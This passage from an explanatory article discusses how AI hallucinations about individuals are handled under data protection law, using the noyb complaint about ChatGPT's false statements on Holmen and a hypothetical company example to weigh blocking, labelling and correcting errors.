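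A regulator may first have to decide whether such statements are personal data. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, Holmen has a strong case, because ChatGPT presented the story as fact.

### Is it enough to block or label the output?

An IAPP article argues that regulators should focus on what AI systems produce rather than how language models work internally, and should consider each system's purpose. This approach is practical because a false statement usually does its harm when somebody reads it, and a developer can block it long before anyone works out why the model produced it. Blocking also avoids the side effects of retraining. A language model has no separate record for each person, so there may be nothing to correct as there would be in a database.

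The main objection to blocking a wrong answer is that the cause of the error remains. If the company blocked the sentence "Tindra is based in Bergen", the model might still list Tindra when someone asked for companies in Bergen. It might also use the wrong city in a calculation without displaying it, or give the same answer in another company's product without the block. A broader block on any answer mentioning both Tindra and Bergen would also hide the true statement that Tindra used to be based there.

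Labels have a similar weakness. OpenAI's general warning that its output may be inaccurate doesn't identify which statement is wrong, and noyb treats that warning in its complaint as an admission that OpenAI cannot meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. A specific label, such as "Bergen is a prediction", is much more useful to a reader, but it wouldn't correct a wrong prediction about Mira's company.

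How much to expect from a block therefore depends on whether there is a source to fix. If an outdated triple or passage caused the error, a block is a reasonable temporary measure, but the company can and should correct the source. If the error came from the model's weights, the best remedy may be to supply the correct fact in the prompt, block the false one, and test both with differently worded questions. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT became less likely to repeat the false story about Holmen once it could search the web. Web search changed the information available to the model, but the improvement doesn't show that the original cause was gone.

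None of these measures reaches people who have already read the wrong answer. Holmen's original conversation remained after OpenAI added web search, and noyb's requests include notifying everyone who received the false output. If Mira's lender had already used "Bergen", the company would have to find that answer in its audit trail and send the lender a correction.
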